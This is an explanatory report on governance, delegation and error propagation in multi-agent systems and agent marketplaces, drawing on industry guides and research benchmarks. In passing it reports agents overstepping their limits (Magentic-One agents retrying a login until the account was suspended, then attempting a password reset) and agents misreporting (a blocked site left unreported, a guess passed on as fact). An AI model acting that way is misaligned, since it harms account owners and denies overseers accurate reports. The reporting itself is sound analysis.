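# Governance and Guardrails for AI Agent Marketplaces Run Through Supervisor Agents

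## What an agent marketplace is and why checking each agent is not enough

An agent marketplace is a shared platform where several parties offer AI agents for hire, or send agents to trade with one another, under common rules. The operator writes the rules and runs the technical systems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now run marketplaces where businesses can buy ready-made agents much as they buy other software, and use them alongside agents from other suppliers. A marketplace is harder to govern than a single agent because the firms that built the agents, the firm that runs the platform and the customer whose money is at stake are often separate organisations, and usually none of them can see the whole job.

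### Agents, principals and supervisors

An agent is a language model inside a software loop. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Inside the loop, it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government by the Australian research body Gradient Institute, defines an agent by this loop. Under this definition, a program that sends one question to a model and pastes the reply into a form is not an agent, because it cannot try something else when the first attempt goes wrong.

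Agents act through tools, which are pieces of software the model can operate, such as a web search, a calendar, a booking form, or a payment system. Any agent can give bad advice, even without tools, but one with a payment tool can also spend money.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deploying organisation runs and governs the agent. The two are often the same, but a travel firm, for example, may run an agent that books trips for someone else. A supervisor agent, which many papers call an orchestrator, takes a goal from its principal, splits it into tasks, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. Those other agents are specialised agents, which their makers build or configure for one kind of task.

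Suppose an organisation wants to hold a two-day conference for forty people and gives a supervisor agent $10,000 to arrange it. The supervisor hires three specialised agents from three suppliers, one to find and book a venue, one to order the catering, and one to book the speakers' travel. It sends each agent a task, collects their bookings and prices, and assembles a plan that fits the budget. Each transfer of a task or result between two agents is called a handoff. All three hired agents are supposed to serve the organisation, but each supplier wrote its own agent's instructions and may profit more from some bookings than from others.

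### Catalogues and trading platforms

The supervisor in this example chooses agents from a catalogue, a marketplace from which an organisation hires agents for its own use. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced its catalogue of third-party agents on 16 July 2025. According to *AI agent products*, an AWS guide for customers, buyers can either send requests to an agent that the vendor hosts or run the agent in their own AWS environment. A buyer who runs the catering agent in its own environment can restrict the agent's network connections and record its activity. If the vendor hosts the agent, the buyer may see only the requests going out and the answers coming in.

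Google requires an administrator to set up an agent before employees can use it. Thomas (2026), in *Enabling the agentic enterprise*, announced that partner-built agents would appear in a gallery inside Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI app for the workplace, where employees can browse agents and request them, subject to the IT department's approval. According to Google Cloud's *Register and manage marketplace agents*, someone first buys the agent, then an administrator adds it to the company's app and enters the authentication details, and then individual users get access. By default, employees see every marketplace agent that their organisation has bought, but the administrator can narrow or widen that view, or delete an agent from the app.

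The third large catalogue is Microsoft's. At its relaunch on 25 September 2025, Microsoft (2025) counted over 3,000 "AI apps and agents". That figure combines apps with agents, so it does not show how many are agents in the strict sense, and Thomas complains in his own announcement that passive chatbots and rigid workflows have flooded the market. All of these sources are sales pages, so they are good evidence of what is for sale and how a purchase works, but they provide no evidence of how often anyone uses the agents or how well the agents perform.

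They also show that a hired agent may itself be a supervisor. Thomas lists one agent from the consultancy EPAM that makes promotional videos by coordinating other agents for visuals, voiceover and music, and another, for supply chains, that directs more than fifty agents. A customer who hires one agent from the gallery can therefore end up using many.

On a trading platform, agents of different principals deal with one another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a platform, with assistant agents representing customers and service agents representing businesses. An agent registers, asks the platform which actions it offers, and can then search, send messages, propose an order, pay and fetch new messages. At the start, the customer's agent does not know which business can fill the order or at what price, and the business's agent does not know the customer's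 budget. The economic case for such platforms is that agents can fill these gaps with little effort by talking, and can discuss options that no business would bother to list on a website. But each side can also exploit what the other does not know, and the simulated agents proved open to manipulation.

Real trading with agents on both sides has happened on a small scale. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ad market for employees in its San Francisco office, with its Claude model buying and selling on their behalf. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards. The agents handled the exchange in ordinary language from listing through counteroffer to close, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. This was an easy test of a market because the participants were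 colleagues trading belongings for gift cards. In commerce, the other side is often still a person. Reid and colleagues cite Pactum's agents, which negotiate with human representatives of Walmart's suppliers.

The conference could involve both kinds of marketplace. The organisation hires its venue agent from a catalogue, and the venue agent then bargains with a hotel's sales agent on a trading platform. The organisation needs to know whether the agent it hires is competent and follows instructions. The hotel's agent may be competent and still be working to get the hotel a higher price.

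### How far the hiring organisation can reach

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. The tiers show which controls an organisation can impose by itself and which it has to ask somebody else for.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. If the conference organiser ran all four agents itself, it could set each agent's goal and permissions, keep all the logs, test the four together before any money moved, and stop any of them at will. This tier can also include agents bought from a vendor. Where a vendor runs an agent or its underlying model but the customer has authority over the system, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and customer as jointly deploying one agent. A catering agent that runs in the organiser's own cloud account, under instructions and permissions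 the organiser sets, would come close to this arrangement.

The conference as described, with each supplier governing its own agent, is an example of federated governance. Several organisations send agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework. That framework consists of an agreement covering obligations, liability and disputes, and infrastructure such as message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Civil aviation works similarly. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries follow shared rules.

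The organiser still governs its supervisor, but it cannot inspect the design, configuration or current state of the venue agent, and its logs cover only its own side. If the travel agent commits to non-refundable fares or sends the speakers' passport details to another company, the organiser cannot reverse either action alone. It has to seek the other side's cooperation, invoke the contract or go to court, all of which are slower than the agents' actions. Shared incident reports, joint testing and monitoring of the whole population of agents would help, but the operator or the participants acting together would have to provide them.

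An open environment has no common framework. For example, the venue agent might find a small hotel outside the marketplace and negotiate with whatever answers the enquiry on the hotel's website. Nobody vouches for that counterparty, and the organiser may not learn whether it was software or a person. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any such counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. An organisation can give its own agent few tools and narrow goals, or restrict it to dealings over shared infrastructure that checks who the other party is, though Reid and colleagues judge that infrastructure largely immature. The conference organiser can't apply these limits directly, because the agent talking to the hotel belongs to the venue supplier. The organiser directly controls only what the supervisor has not yet handed over, mainly the rest of the $10,000.

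So one small job can involve more than one tier, and it can change tier partway through. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there, but this does not quite fit a caution elsewhere in their report. When a supplier starts using an agent to answer enquiries that its staff used to answer by hand, the customer's system gains an agent that the customer does not govern, and the customer may not have made any choice.

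### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

Marketplace operators already do some checking of agents before admitting them. According to Thomas, each agent that Google features has passed a four-step evaluation of basic functionality, output accuracy, autonomous execution and enterprise standards. These criteria are sensible, but as listed, they are all properties of a single agent.

Suppose the three conference agents pass their individual checks. The venue agent finds a good hall at a low price and pays a non-refundable deposit, and the catering agent does the same with a caterer. But the hall admits only its in-house caterer. Each agent completed its task as written, yet the organiser has paid for food it cannot serve. No test of the venue agent alone would have caught this, because the fault lies in the information the two agents exchanged or failed to exchange.

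"A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, put it. They deliberately took the easiest case, in which one organisation controls every agent, and still identified six ways for the group to fail:

- One agent's errors pass to others and gain strength on the way.
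- Agents misread or lose information in their messages, or get stuck in conversational loops.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce each other's mistakes when they ought to check them independently.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.
- Each agent pursues an aim that is reasonable for its own task, and the overall result is poor.

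They aimed to identify these failures and explain how to analyse them. The list shows that the failures can happen even under unified control, but not how often they will happen in any particular system.

In a hypothetical case from the 2026 report, a small omission leads to the wrong booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Neither agent would look defective to an examiner who watched it alone.

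The other route to failure is an error cascade, in which one agent makes an ordinary mistake and other agents accept it and build on it. For example, if the supervisor writes down 400 guests when the organisation said 40, the venue and catering agents can follow their instructions perfectly and still go far over budget. Checking individual agents is still useful because a cascade needs a first error, and Reid and colleagues expect more reliable agents to make fewer of these errors.

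Firms already manage contractors who misunderstand one another, and Reid and colleagues accept that many of the same practices carry over to agents. These include limiting each role's permissions, stopping one actor from both initiating and approving a payment, keeping audit trails and vetting suppliers. But some assumptions behind these practices do not hold for agents. Agents can pass a failure along faster than a person can step in. A company may run many copies of one agent, so a single flaw appears in all of them at once, unlike in a workforce of people who think independently. Dismissal or legal liability does not deter an agent, whose identity may last no longer than the task, so a person or organisation has to be accountable for it.

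The natural remedy is to test the assembled system, which is feasible when one organisation owns all the parts. But a conference organiser cannot put three suppliers' agents into its own test environment, and may not know which hotel agents they will interact with. It can test against stand-ins for the missing agents, but the results are only as good as its guesses about how the real ones behave.

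### How much of this exists

In mid-2026, deliberately connected agents were still rare among the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted, which included online marketplaces, insurers, financial services companies and start-ups that supply agents. Many had several agents but were not building systems in which those agents worked together by design. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

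Organisations mostly used agents in two ways. Internal agents helped staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person could review the output or software could verify it. Customer-facing agents had narrow duties and strict guardrails, which are technical controls that prevent, stop or limit an agent's errors and unwanted actions. In some customer-facing systems, one agent routed a customer's query to a specialist agent. Usually only one agent was active at a time, and it received the full original context, so there was little room for misunderstanding. The clearest exception was programming, where commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Agents also interacted by accident, through documents, calendars and code that several of them could edit.

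These findings are narrow and describe the market at one point in time. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for consultations on industry practice, and they present the results as a picture of an early market. But they had no catalogue to sell, and their account seems at odds with the operators' long lists of agents. Both can be true, since a supplier can list an agent long before many customers connect it to anything.

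Related developments are moving faster. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases. Reid and colleagues also cite work by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that among tools developers publish for agents to use, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. It is unclear from either fact how many organisations run a supervisor with hired agents under it. Records of failure are also limited. Public incident databases mainly capture harms that have already become public, and companies tend not to disclose the subtler faults they find internally.

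## How a supervisor agent divides, assigns and combines work

The conference supervisor starts with a goal, $10,000 and a catalogue of agents it can hire. The best-known template for what it does next is *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft Research. *Magentic-One* describes a supervisor that directs four specialised agents. One browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The supervisor writes the plan in an outer loop and carries it out one step at a time in an inner loop. Microsoft built all four agents, so the supervisor could read everything they reported, whereas a supervisor that hires from a marketplace has only what each supplier's agent sends back.

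### The loop on the conference job

A supervisor first interprets the goal. In Magentic-One, it does this by writing a task ledger, a note that lists facts that are given or verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. For the conference, the forty guests and the $10,000 are given, hall prices need looking up, the catering budget per head needs working out, and "most speakers will fly" is a guess. Labelling guesses lets the supervisor use what its model learned in training without treating it as established. But the supervisor has only that general knowledge and what the organiser told it, so if the organiser forgot to mention that two guests use wheelchairs, it may plan for a hall at the top of a staircase.

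The supervisor reads the ledger and a short description of each available agent, then writes a list of steps in ordinary language and assigns each step to an agent. It has no other information about the agents, as the comparison of agent designs in *AgentX* (2025) shows. Microsoft's developers wrote the descriptions of their own agents, but in a marketplace the supplier would usually write them and has a reason to overstate what its agent can do. Planning also fails when the split hides a dependency, such as the hall's rule against outside caterers. Some kinds of work are harder to split than others. When a language model graded supervisors in *SwarmBench* (2026) on dividing, delegating and combining work, they divided mathematical problems worst.

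The supervisor then picks an agent for the current step, which can be harder when there are more candidates. Fourney and colleagues, whose supervisor had only four agents to choose from, suspect that agents a task does not need distract the supervisor and may lower its performance. A supervisor that learns by trial and error and shares one reward with its whole team may also learn to send nearly every task to a single agent that is slightly better than average, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such training.

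Next the supervisor writes the assignment, which may be all that the hired agent learns about the job. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) examined this step by giving supervisors simple factual questions to pass on to agents with web search. One question was about the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, acting as supervisor, told its agent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the novel the user had asked about.

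GPT-5 often added details of this kind. When it had to delegate every question, its additions about the medium (book, song or film) were right 93% of the time for books published before its training data ended, and 6% of the time for newer ones. A conference supervisor could make the same mistake about a hotel that changed its name last month. Banning added details would also exclude correct ones, such as the author's name, that help the agent find the right item.

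While the agents work, the supervisor keeps a second note, the progress ledger. In each round, the supervisor uses it to answer five questions: is the request complete, is the team repeating itself, is it making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction should that agent get? If the supervisor finds a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a stall counter. Its answers depend on what the agents report, so it can miss a failure that no agent mentions. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' runs, a supervisor told an agent to get growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The agent did not report the block, and the supervisor kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. On questions where a website refused access, a single agent doing its own searches got about 73% right, compared with 54% when a supervisor had to delegate.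 Lost error reports probably explain part of that gap, though the experiment does not isolate their effect.

The supervisor can be too lenient or too strict when it checks a result. When Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o label the causes of Magentic-One's errors, the second most common label was finishing a task without proper verification. For example, the conference supervisor may read "hall booked" without knowing whether the venue agent has a confirmation or only saw a price on a page.

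A supervisor may also reassign a task that an agent has already answered correctly. In Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, supervisors did this with between 6% and 9% of such tasks, though they rarely contradicted a correct answer. Repeating a booking could leave the organiser with two halls, whereas repeating a search only costs a little money. Yet *Agent Mesh* (2026), a paper on delegating actions that are not safe to repeat, lists automatic retry among the usual safeguards in agent software, along with a cap on steps and a time limit.

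If the stall counter passes its limit, which Fourney and colleagues set at two, the supervisor stops assigning work. It reviews what went wrong and what it has learned, then revises the ledger and the plan. The agents clear their memory of the job and start again, but their earlier actions remain in effect. The new plan will account for a deposit the venue agent has already paid only if the supervisor recorded the payment. Agents can also do damage before they give up. During development, Magentic-One's agents repeated a failed login until the website suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a later design, requires the supervisor to get the user's approval for a new plan.

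Finally, the supervisor decides the job is done and combines the results. In Magentic-One, it reviews the full transcript and the ledger, then gives an answer or its best guess. The conference supervisor instead has summaries from three suppliers. It can add up the prices but may not be able to tell whether "refreshments included" in the hall's quote covers the coffee that the catering agent also ordered.

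A supervisor can pass on an agent's guess without saying that it is a guess. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, the supervisor, GPT-5, asked its agent about a film. The agent guessed 1913, although its search results had shown the right book three times, and GPT-5 gave 1913 as the answer. Developers have also given little attention to how a supervisor decides when to stop, and the survey of supervisor training found no work that explicitly trains this decision.

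### Who keeps control of the job

Many supervisors run only part of this loop. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs*, developers first have to decide which agent owns the final answer to the user. A router reads the request and picks a specialist, which then takes over the conversation and owns the answer. OpenAI uses the word "handoff" only for this kind of transfer. Routing works well when a customer has one problem that one specialist can solve, but it suits the conference poorly because nobody tracks the total budget once the venue agent has taken over.

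A supervisor that calls other agents as tools keeps control of the task. It sends a request to a specialist, gets a result back and decides what to do next. The documentation for Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, lists benefits that include a clear chain of command and the freedom to add or remove specialists without changing the rest of the system. This arrangement suits jobs whose parts are fairly separate and whose results are short.

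Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* describes a supervisor-led system generalised from several customers' deployments. The supervisor checks whether a business user's question is in scope and delegates it to specialist agents that query company data, run code in a sealed-off environment or draw on confidential documents. Microsoft's hosting service gives each agent an identity, isolates its sessions and supports activity records. The customer remains responsible for authorisation, the effects on its business and evidence that the whole system behaves correctly.

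Written ledgers are most useful when the steps are not known in advance, and Microsoft recommends them for such tasks. Its Agent Framework includes a version of the Magentic-One loop, in which a manager agent plans, assigns work, checks progress after each round and revises the plan when the team stalls (Microsoft, 2026). According to the documentation, developers can cap the number of rounds, stalls and restarts, and can require a person to approve or amend the plan before work begins. Microsoft also warns that the method's performance is "untested" outside the original four-agent design, a warning that applies to any team hired from a marketplace catalogue.

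Fourney and colleagues replaced their supervisor with a simple one that only chose which agent should act next, and performance on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and tools to answer, fell by 31%. The simple supervisor had no ledgers, plan, loop detection or explicit instructions for the agents, so the result does not show how much the ledgers alone contributed.

A supervisor that keeps its ledger in free text can also record progress that never happened. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, uses a ledger with fixed fields for each task's number, description, owner and status. Software checks that every pending task has an owner. This check would catch a catering task that no agent had taken on, but not a false entry that the caterer had confirmed.

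Developers can run the loop themselves or leave it to a vendor, and OpenAI offers both options. Its Agents API has multi-agent orchestration built in, while its Agents SDK leaves deployment, storage and approvals to the customer's own application. Using the SDK takes more work but gives the customer more places to add its own checks.

Supervisors can also direct other supervisors. Microsoft's toolkit makes this easy because each supervised team is an ordinary workflow that developers can build into a larger one. It is also likely in a marketplace, since some listed agents already run teams of their own. Adding a layer makes sense when a job is too large for one supervisor to follow, or when a supplier sells its team only as a unit. However, the top supervisor then sees less of the work. If the venue agent hires a pricing agent and a contracts agent, the conference supervisor receives one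 summary of what may have been a long disagreement between them. The experiments by Fourney, Stojanovska and their colleagues used a single layer of supervision, so they do not measure how much information is lost when a second is added.

### Peers, fixed workflows and single agents

Some jobs do not need a supervisor. In a peer-to-peer system, each agent decides which agent should act next. This suits jobs where no agent has the right to direct the others, as when the venue agent bargains with a hotel's sales agent. It also avoids depending on one supervisor's judgement. However, no agent is responsible for finishing the job. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems can get stuck in endless conversation without reaching the goal. How the agents are arranged also affects how far an error spreads.

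In a fixed workflow, the other extreme, a programmer writes the order of steps into software and the agents fill in the content of each step. This is probably the better choice if the organiser runs the same conference every spring, because the software can block food orders until someone has checked the hall's catering rules, and the organiser can test the sequence in advance. It works badly when something unforeseen happens, such as the hall flooding a week before the event, because the program has no step for that.

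The third alternative is one agent that does everything itself, and it has done surprisingly well in tests. Stojanovska and colleagues tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) on requests for four kinds of facts: release years of books, ages of Nobel laureates, national growth rates and launch years of products. Each request contained several independent items, so it was easy to divide. The same model served as both supervisor and searching agent, but the supervisor could not search. One set of facts predated the end of the models' training data, and the other was newer.

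| Arrangement | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model without web search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Supervisor that may delegate or answer from memory | 74% | 64% |
| Supervisor that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Across 32 combinations of model, subject and period, the supervisor that had to delegate did worse than the single agent in 21, better in 10 and the same in one. The effect varied widely between models. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 scored 89% alone and 35% as a supervisor that had to delegate. Qwen, the weakest model working alone, usually did better when it had to delegate. Better instructions helped little. When Stojanovska and colleagues told the searching agents to report pages they could not open, GPT-5's score on growth rates as a supervisor that had to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, but gpt-oss-120b's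 fell from 73% to 64%.

These were short lists of unrelated questions, so they did little to test a supervisor's main advantage, which is that it can split a long job's details across several memories instead of crowding them into one. Fourney and colleagues saw hints of that advantage in Magentic-One, which compared better with rival systems on hard tasks than on easy ones. They suggest that supervision adds a fixed overhead that is worthwhile on long tasks but creates extra chances for error on short ones. In 2024, that overhead was dozens of model calls, perhaps several dollars, and tens of minutes per task.

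A single agent is a sensible default when it can reach every tool the job needs and the material fits in its working memory. In a marketplace, one agent often can't reach every tool. If only the venue supplier's agent can use a hotel chain's booking system, the organiser has to delegate the booking even if delegating is less accurate, but it could still keep the budget and the schedule with one agent.

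### How often the supervisor is to blame

Zhu and colleagues attribute 67.7% of failed tasks in supervised systems to the supervisor and 32.3% (32.4% in the paper's introduction) to the agents carrying out its assignments.

Researchers built four systems with GPT-4o as the supervisor. One wrote research reports, one handled programming, one operated websites, and one answered questions from news and a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. After running the systems on public benchmarks, they sorted the failures by hand, attributing mistakes in planning or choosing agents to the supervisor and mistakes in using tools to the executing agent. The supervisor's share of failures was highest in the question-answering system, at 79.0%, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. It was lowest in the web system, at 63.8%, because agents ran into broken image links and unexpected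 page content.

Many failures do not fit neatly into one of the two categories. In the case of *The Calamity Club*, the supervisor wrongly asked for a film and the agent then ignored good evidence, but each failure is counted against only one of them. Zhu and colleagues also point out a bias in their method. A supervisor can often make up for an agent's error by rearranging the work, but the extra burden may lead to a later mistake that is counted against the supervisor. *Agent Mesh* describes failures that were no agent's fault, in which safety machinery, such as a gate that blocked correct work, prevented a competent agent from succeeding.

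The figure is also a share of failures, not a measure of how often supervisors fail. A supervisor takes part in every step, so it has more opportunities to err than any one agent. Zhu and colleagues do not report how consistently different annotators would have sorted the same cases. The study supports paying close attention to the supervisor, but it used one supervisor model from 2024 and teams whose members all worked for the same side, so two-thirds is not a reliable estimate for a marketplace.

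To explain why supervisors lose their way, Zhu and colleagues measured how unsure a supervisor is about which agent to call next. If it gives agent *i* the probability *pᵢ*, its uncertainty, or entropy, is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. This is zero when the supervisor is certain and highest when all agents seem equally suitable. They model how it changes over time *t* as

*H*(*t*) = *A*e^(−γ*t*) sin(ω*t* + φ) + β ln(*t* + 1) + *H*₀

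The first term is an oscillation that dies away as the supervisor works out which agents it needs. The second grows as old messages pile up, and *H*₀ is a constant baseline. The curve closely followed the records of six models. However, it has six adjustable parameters and the main fit covers only six steps, so a close match is weak evidence that the physical analogy is right.

On a set of 679 artificial tasks, models that reasoned at length before each decision made worse supervisors. GPT-5 got 30.2% of individual steps right at its low reasoning setting and 25.1% at its high one, and the low setting used about 69% less text. Zhu and colleagues think the model's own reasoning crowds out the instructions and the agents' reports. Their comparison fits that explanation but does not test it directly. Of about two dozen models, the best supervisor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 44% of the tasks.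 Stronger models have since appeared, so the ranking is out of date, but buyers still have reason to test a model as a supervisor before relying on its scores for solo work.

### Which failures a supervisor can recover from

People can disagree about how to classify failures after the fact. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this disagreement by using tasks with known answers and deliberately introducing the errors. It also gives separate scores for task division and choice of method.

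The task-division test used small arithmetic problems of the form (a + b) × (c − d), which have one correct division into three steps. It measured delegation fidelity, the share of the correct intermediate results that the model's division contains. Claude scored 1.00 when it had to plan the steps and 0.37 when it answered in one go, although its final answer was right every time in both cases. Delegation fidelity therefore shows whether the work exists in separate pieces that a supervisor could assign or audit, which a check of the final answer misses. A high score here doesn't prove good planning in general, because a task such as organizing a conference has many correct divisions.

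In the second test, a router had to decide whether to use a tool, write code, split the task or simply reason about it. A router that relied on keywords and category flags got all 16 ordinary cases right but none of the 10 in which the flags were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 26 right, but a simple program that compared each task's wording with sample descriptions also got the 10 difficult cases right. Reading the description mattered more than having an advanced model. A marketplace that matched jobs to agents by category tags alone would risk the same errors when tags were missing or misleading.

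In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Claude a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous stage's result, and planted one of five faults. Recovery meant reaching the correct final number. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager. The conference examples in the table illustrate each fault.

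| Planted fault | How it might look in the conference job | Recovery, plain arithmetic | Recovery, loan application |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | The hotel's booking form returns an error | 100% | 70% |
| The assignment is ambiguous | "Arrange the food", with no number of guests | 30% | 40% |
| False information enters the working notes | The notes list 400 guests instead of 40 | 0% | 0% |
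| Agents' results conflict | The hall and the caterer confirm different dates | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | The travel agent buys fares before the date is fixed | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed in the arithmetic version, Claude did the calculation by hand. Retrying did not repair the three faults at the bottom of the table, because the false information was still there on the second attempt, and the retry only delayed detection. Two other Claude models showed nearly the same pattern. Chen and colleagues also measured the cascade radius, the number of later stages that came out wrong. Excluding tool failures, it averaged 0.93 in three-stage chains and 4.67 in seven-stage chains.

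The experiment used one Claude model working through a series of stages, rather than separate agents, and the faults were written into its prompts. Each stage had to use the previous result, so a wrong number would spread almost by design, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The zeros therefore should not be read as a forecast for real systems. The contrast between faults is more informative, because an error message signals that something is wrong, while a plausible false number does not.

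A further test by Chen and colleagues supports that reading. They allowed the model to correct anything suspicious. When they also gave it the true value from just before the fault, it recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. Without that value, it recovered from 8%. For the conference, this suggests that the supervisor should keep the organiser's original request where no agent can alter it, and check each booking against that request, not its own notes.

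## How one agent's error spreads to the others

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues use a hypothetical manufacturer with four agents to show how an error cascade grows from an honest mistake. The forecasting agent analyses seasonal trends well but misreads a bar chart, and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. The production agent sees the forecast and the incoming materials, so it moves workers off other products and books overtime. The logistics agent then reserves trucks and warehouse space in three states.

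The wrong number stays the same after the first step, but each agent commits more money to it, and the evidence for it appears to grow. By the time the production agent starts work, the purchase orders agree with the forecast because they were copied from it. Anyone who checked the production plan against the purchase orders would find nothing wrong.

A human planner would probably question a tenfold jump in demand. Reid and colleagues argue that agents typically accept such a figure as valid, and that the uneven abilities of language models make this riskier. A model can be excellent at market analysis and poor at reading charts, so success on hard tasks doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. A venue agent that negotiates well with hotels could still misread the capacity on a floor plan.

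A cascade can also start with a true statement. In another of their invented cases, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands switch on appliances at once, and the substation fails again.

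Misunderstandings of this kind are common in real systems. Reid and colleagues cite the failure taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), where Cemri and colleagues attributed roughly one in three failures to miscoordination between agents. Some agents drifted away from the task or didn't act on the reasoning they had given the others. Others held back information or failed to ask about something unclear. Cemri and colleagues trace these failures to agents' poor models of what their peers know, need or are about to do. The remaining failures had other causes, so clearer messages would fix only part of the problem.

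### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a job passes through five stages, and each stage does its own part correctly 95% of the time. If an error at any stage spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Now add a check after each stage that catches and repairs 60% of the errors. The share of work that leaves a stage with an error falls from 5% to 2%, and the whole chain succeeds 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of the time. A check that runs on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots. If it repairs only 20% of the errors, 4% get through at each stage and the chain succeeds about 82% of the time. For *n* stages with error rate *e* and a check that repairs a share *c* of the errors, the chance of success is

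*R* = [1 − *e*(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

| Stages | No check | Check repairs 20% | Check repairs 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 88% | 94% |
| 5 | 77% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 66% | 82% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any real system. They assume that each stage has the same 5% chance of error on every job, whatever happened at earlier stages. Real agents can break this assumption in several ways.

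Agents built on one model tend to find the same jobs hard. If 5% of jobs included a handwritten floor plan that the model could not read, and all five agents failed on exactly those jobs, each agent would be right 95% of the time and so would the whole chain. The formula's 77% would be too pessimistic. However, a check that uses the same model would repair none of these errors, so the formula's increase to 90% for a checked chain could overstate what the check contributes.

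A correct result can also make the next stage harder. If the venue agent books a suitable hall but leaves out the delivery hours, the catering agent is more likely to fail. If reliability dropped to 90% at each of the four later stages, the unchecked chain would succeed only 62% of the time.

The formula for an unchecked chain doesn't account for later agents sometimes repairing earlier mistakes, though this may not help much. According to Reid and colleagues, Barrak found that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors in a pipeline where one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. The formula also doesn't account for the errors a check can introduce by changing something that was right.

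### A supervisor's error and a specialised agent's error

The supervisor for the conference instructs each specialised agent directly. If it writes the wrong date in its plan, every agent receives that date, and the hall, the food and the flights will all be booked for the wrong day. Comparing the bookings would not reveal the mistake, because they would all agree with one another.

If only the catering agent has the wrong date, its booking conflicts with the other two. The supervisor can notice the conflict when it combines the results, if it compares the dates. But if the venue agent reports the wrong capacity and the supervisor copies it into its ledger, the supervisor can pass the error on to every other agent in later assignments.

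Barrak's results are consistent with this. Reid and colleagues report that a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure in that pipeline. But every later step follows the plan, so some of the effect may come from the plan's position rather than from anything special about planning.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared errors that many agents receive with errors that only one agent receives. They gave teams of agents questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and planted errors in the material. The teams worked in six arrangements: a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. They ran each arrangement with three models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

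When the error was in the input that the agents shared, average accuracy across the six arrangements fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. This is the closest measurement of how the effects of a supervisor's error differ from those of a specialised agent's, but it is indirect because the false material came from outside the team. A supervisor's error would arrive as an instruction, which agents might question either less or more.

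The loss of accuracy also depended on how the agents were arranged. When the shared input contained an error, teams using an older 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 38% accuracy to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before Yu and colleagues planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was false. A buyer therefore can't assume that a team of stronger agents will resist errors in the brief it is given.

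### Predicting how far an error will travel

Testing every error at every point in every arrangement of agents would take a great many runs. To reduce that number, Yu and colleagues propose REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). They measure how each agent responds to errors, then combine those measurements to predict what the whole team will do.

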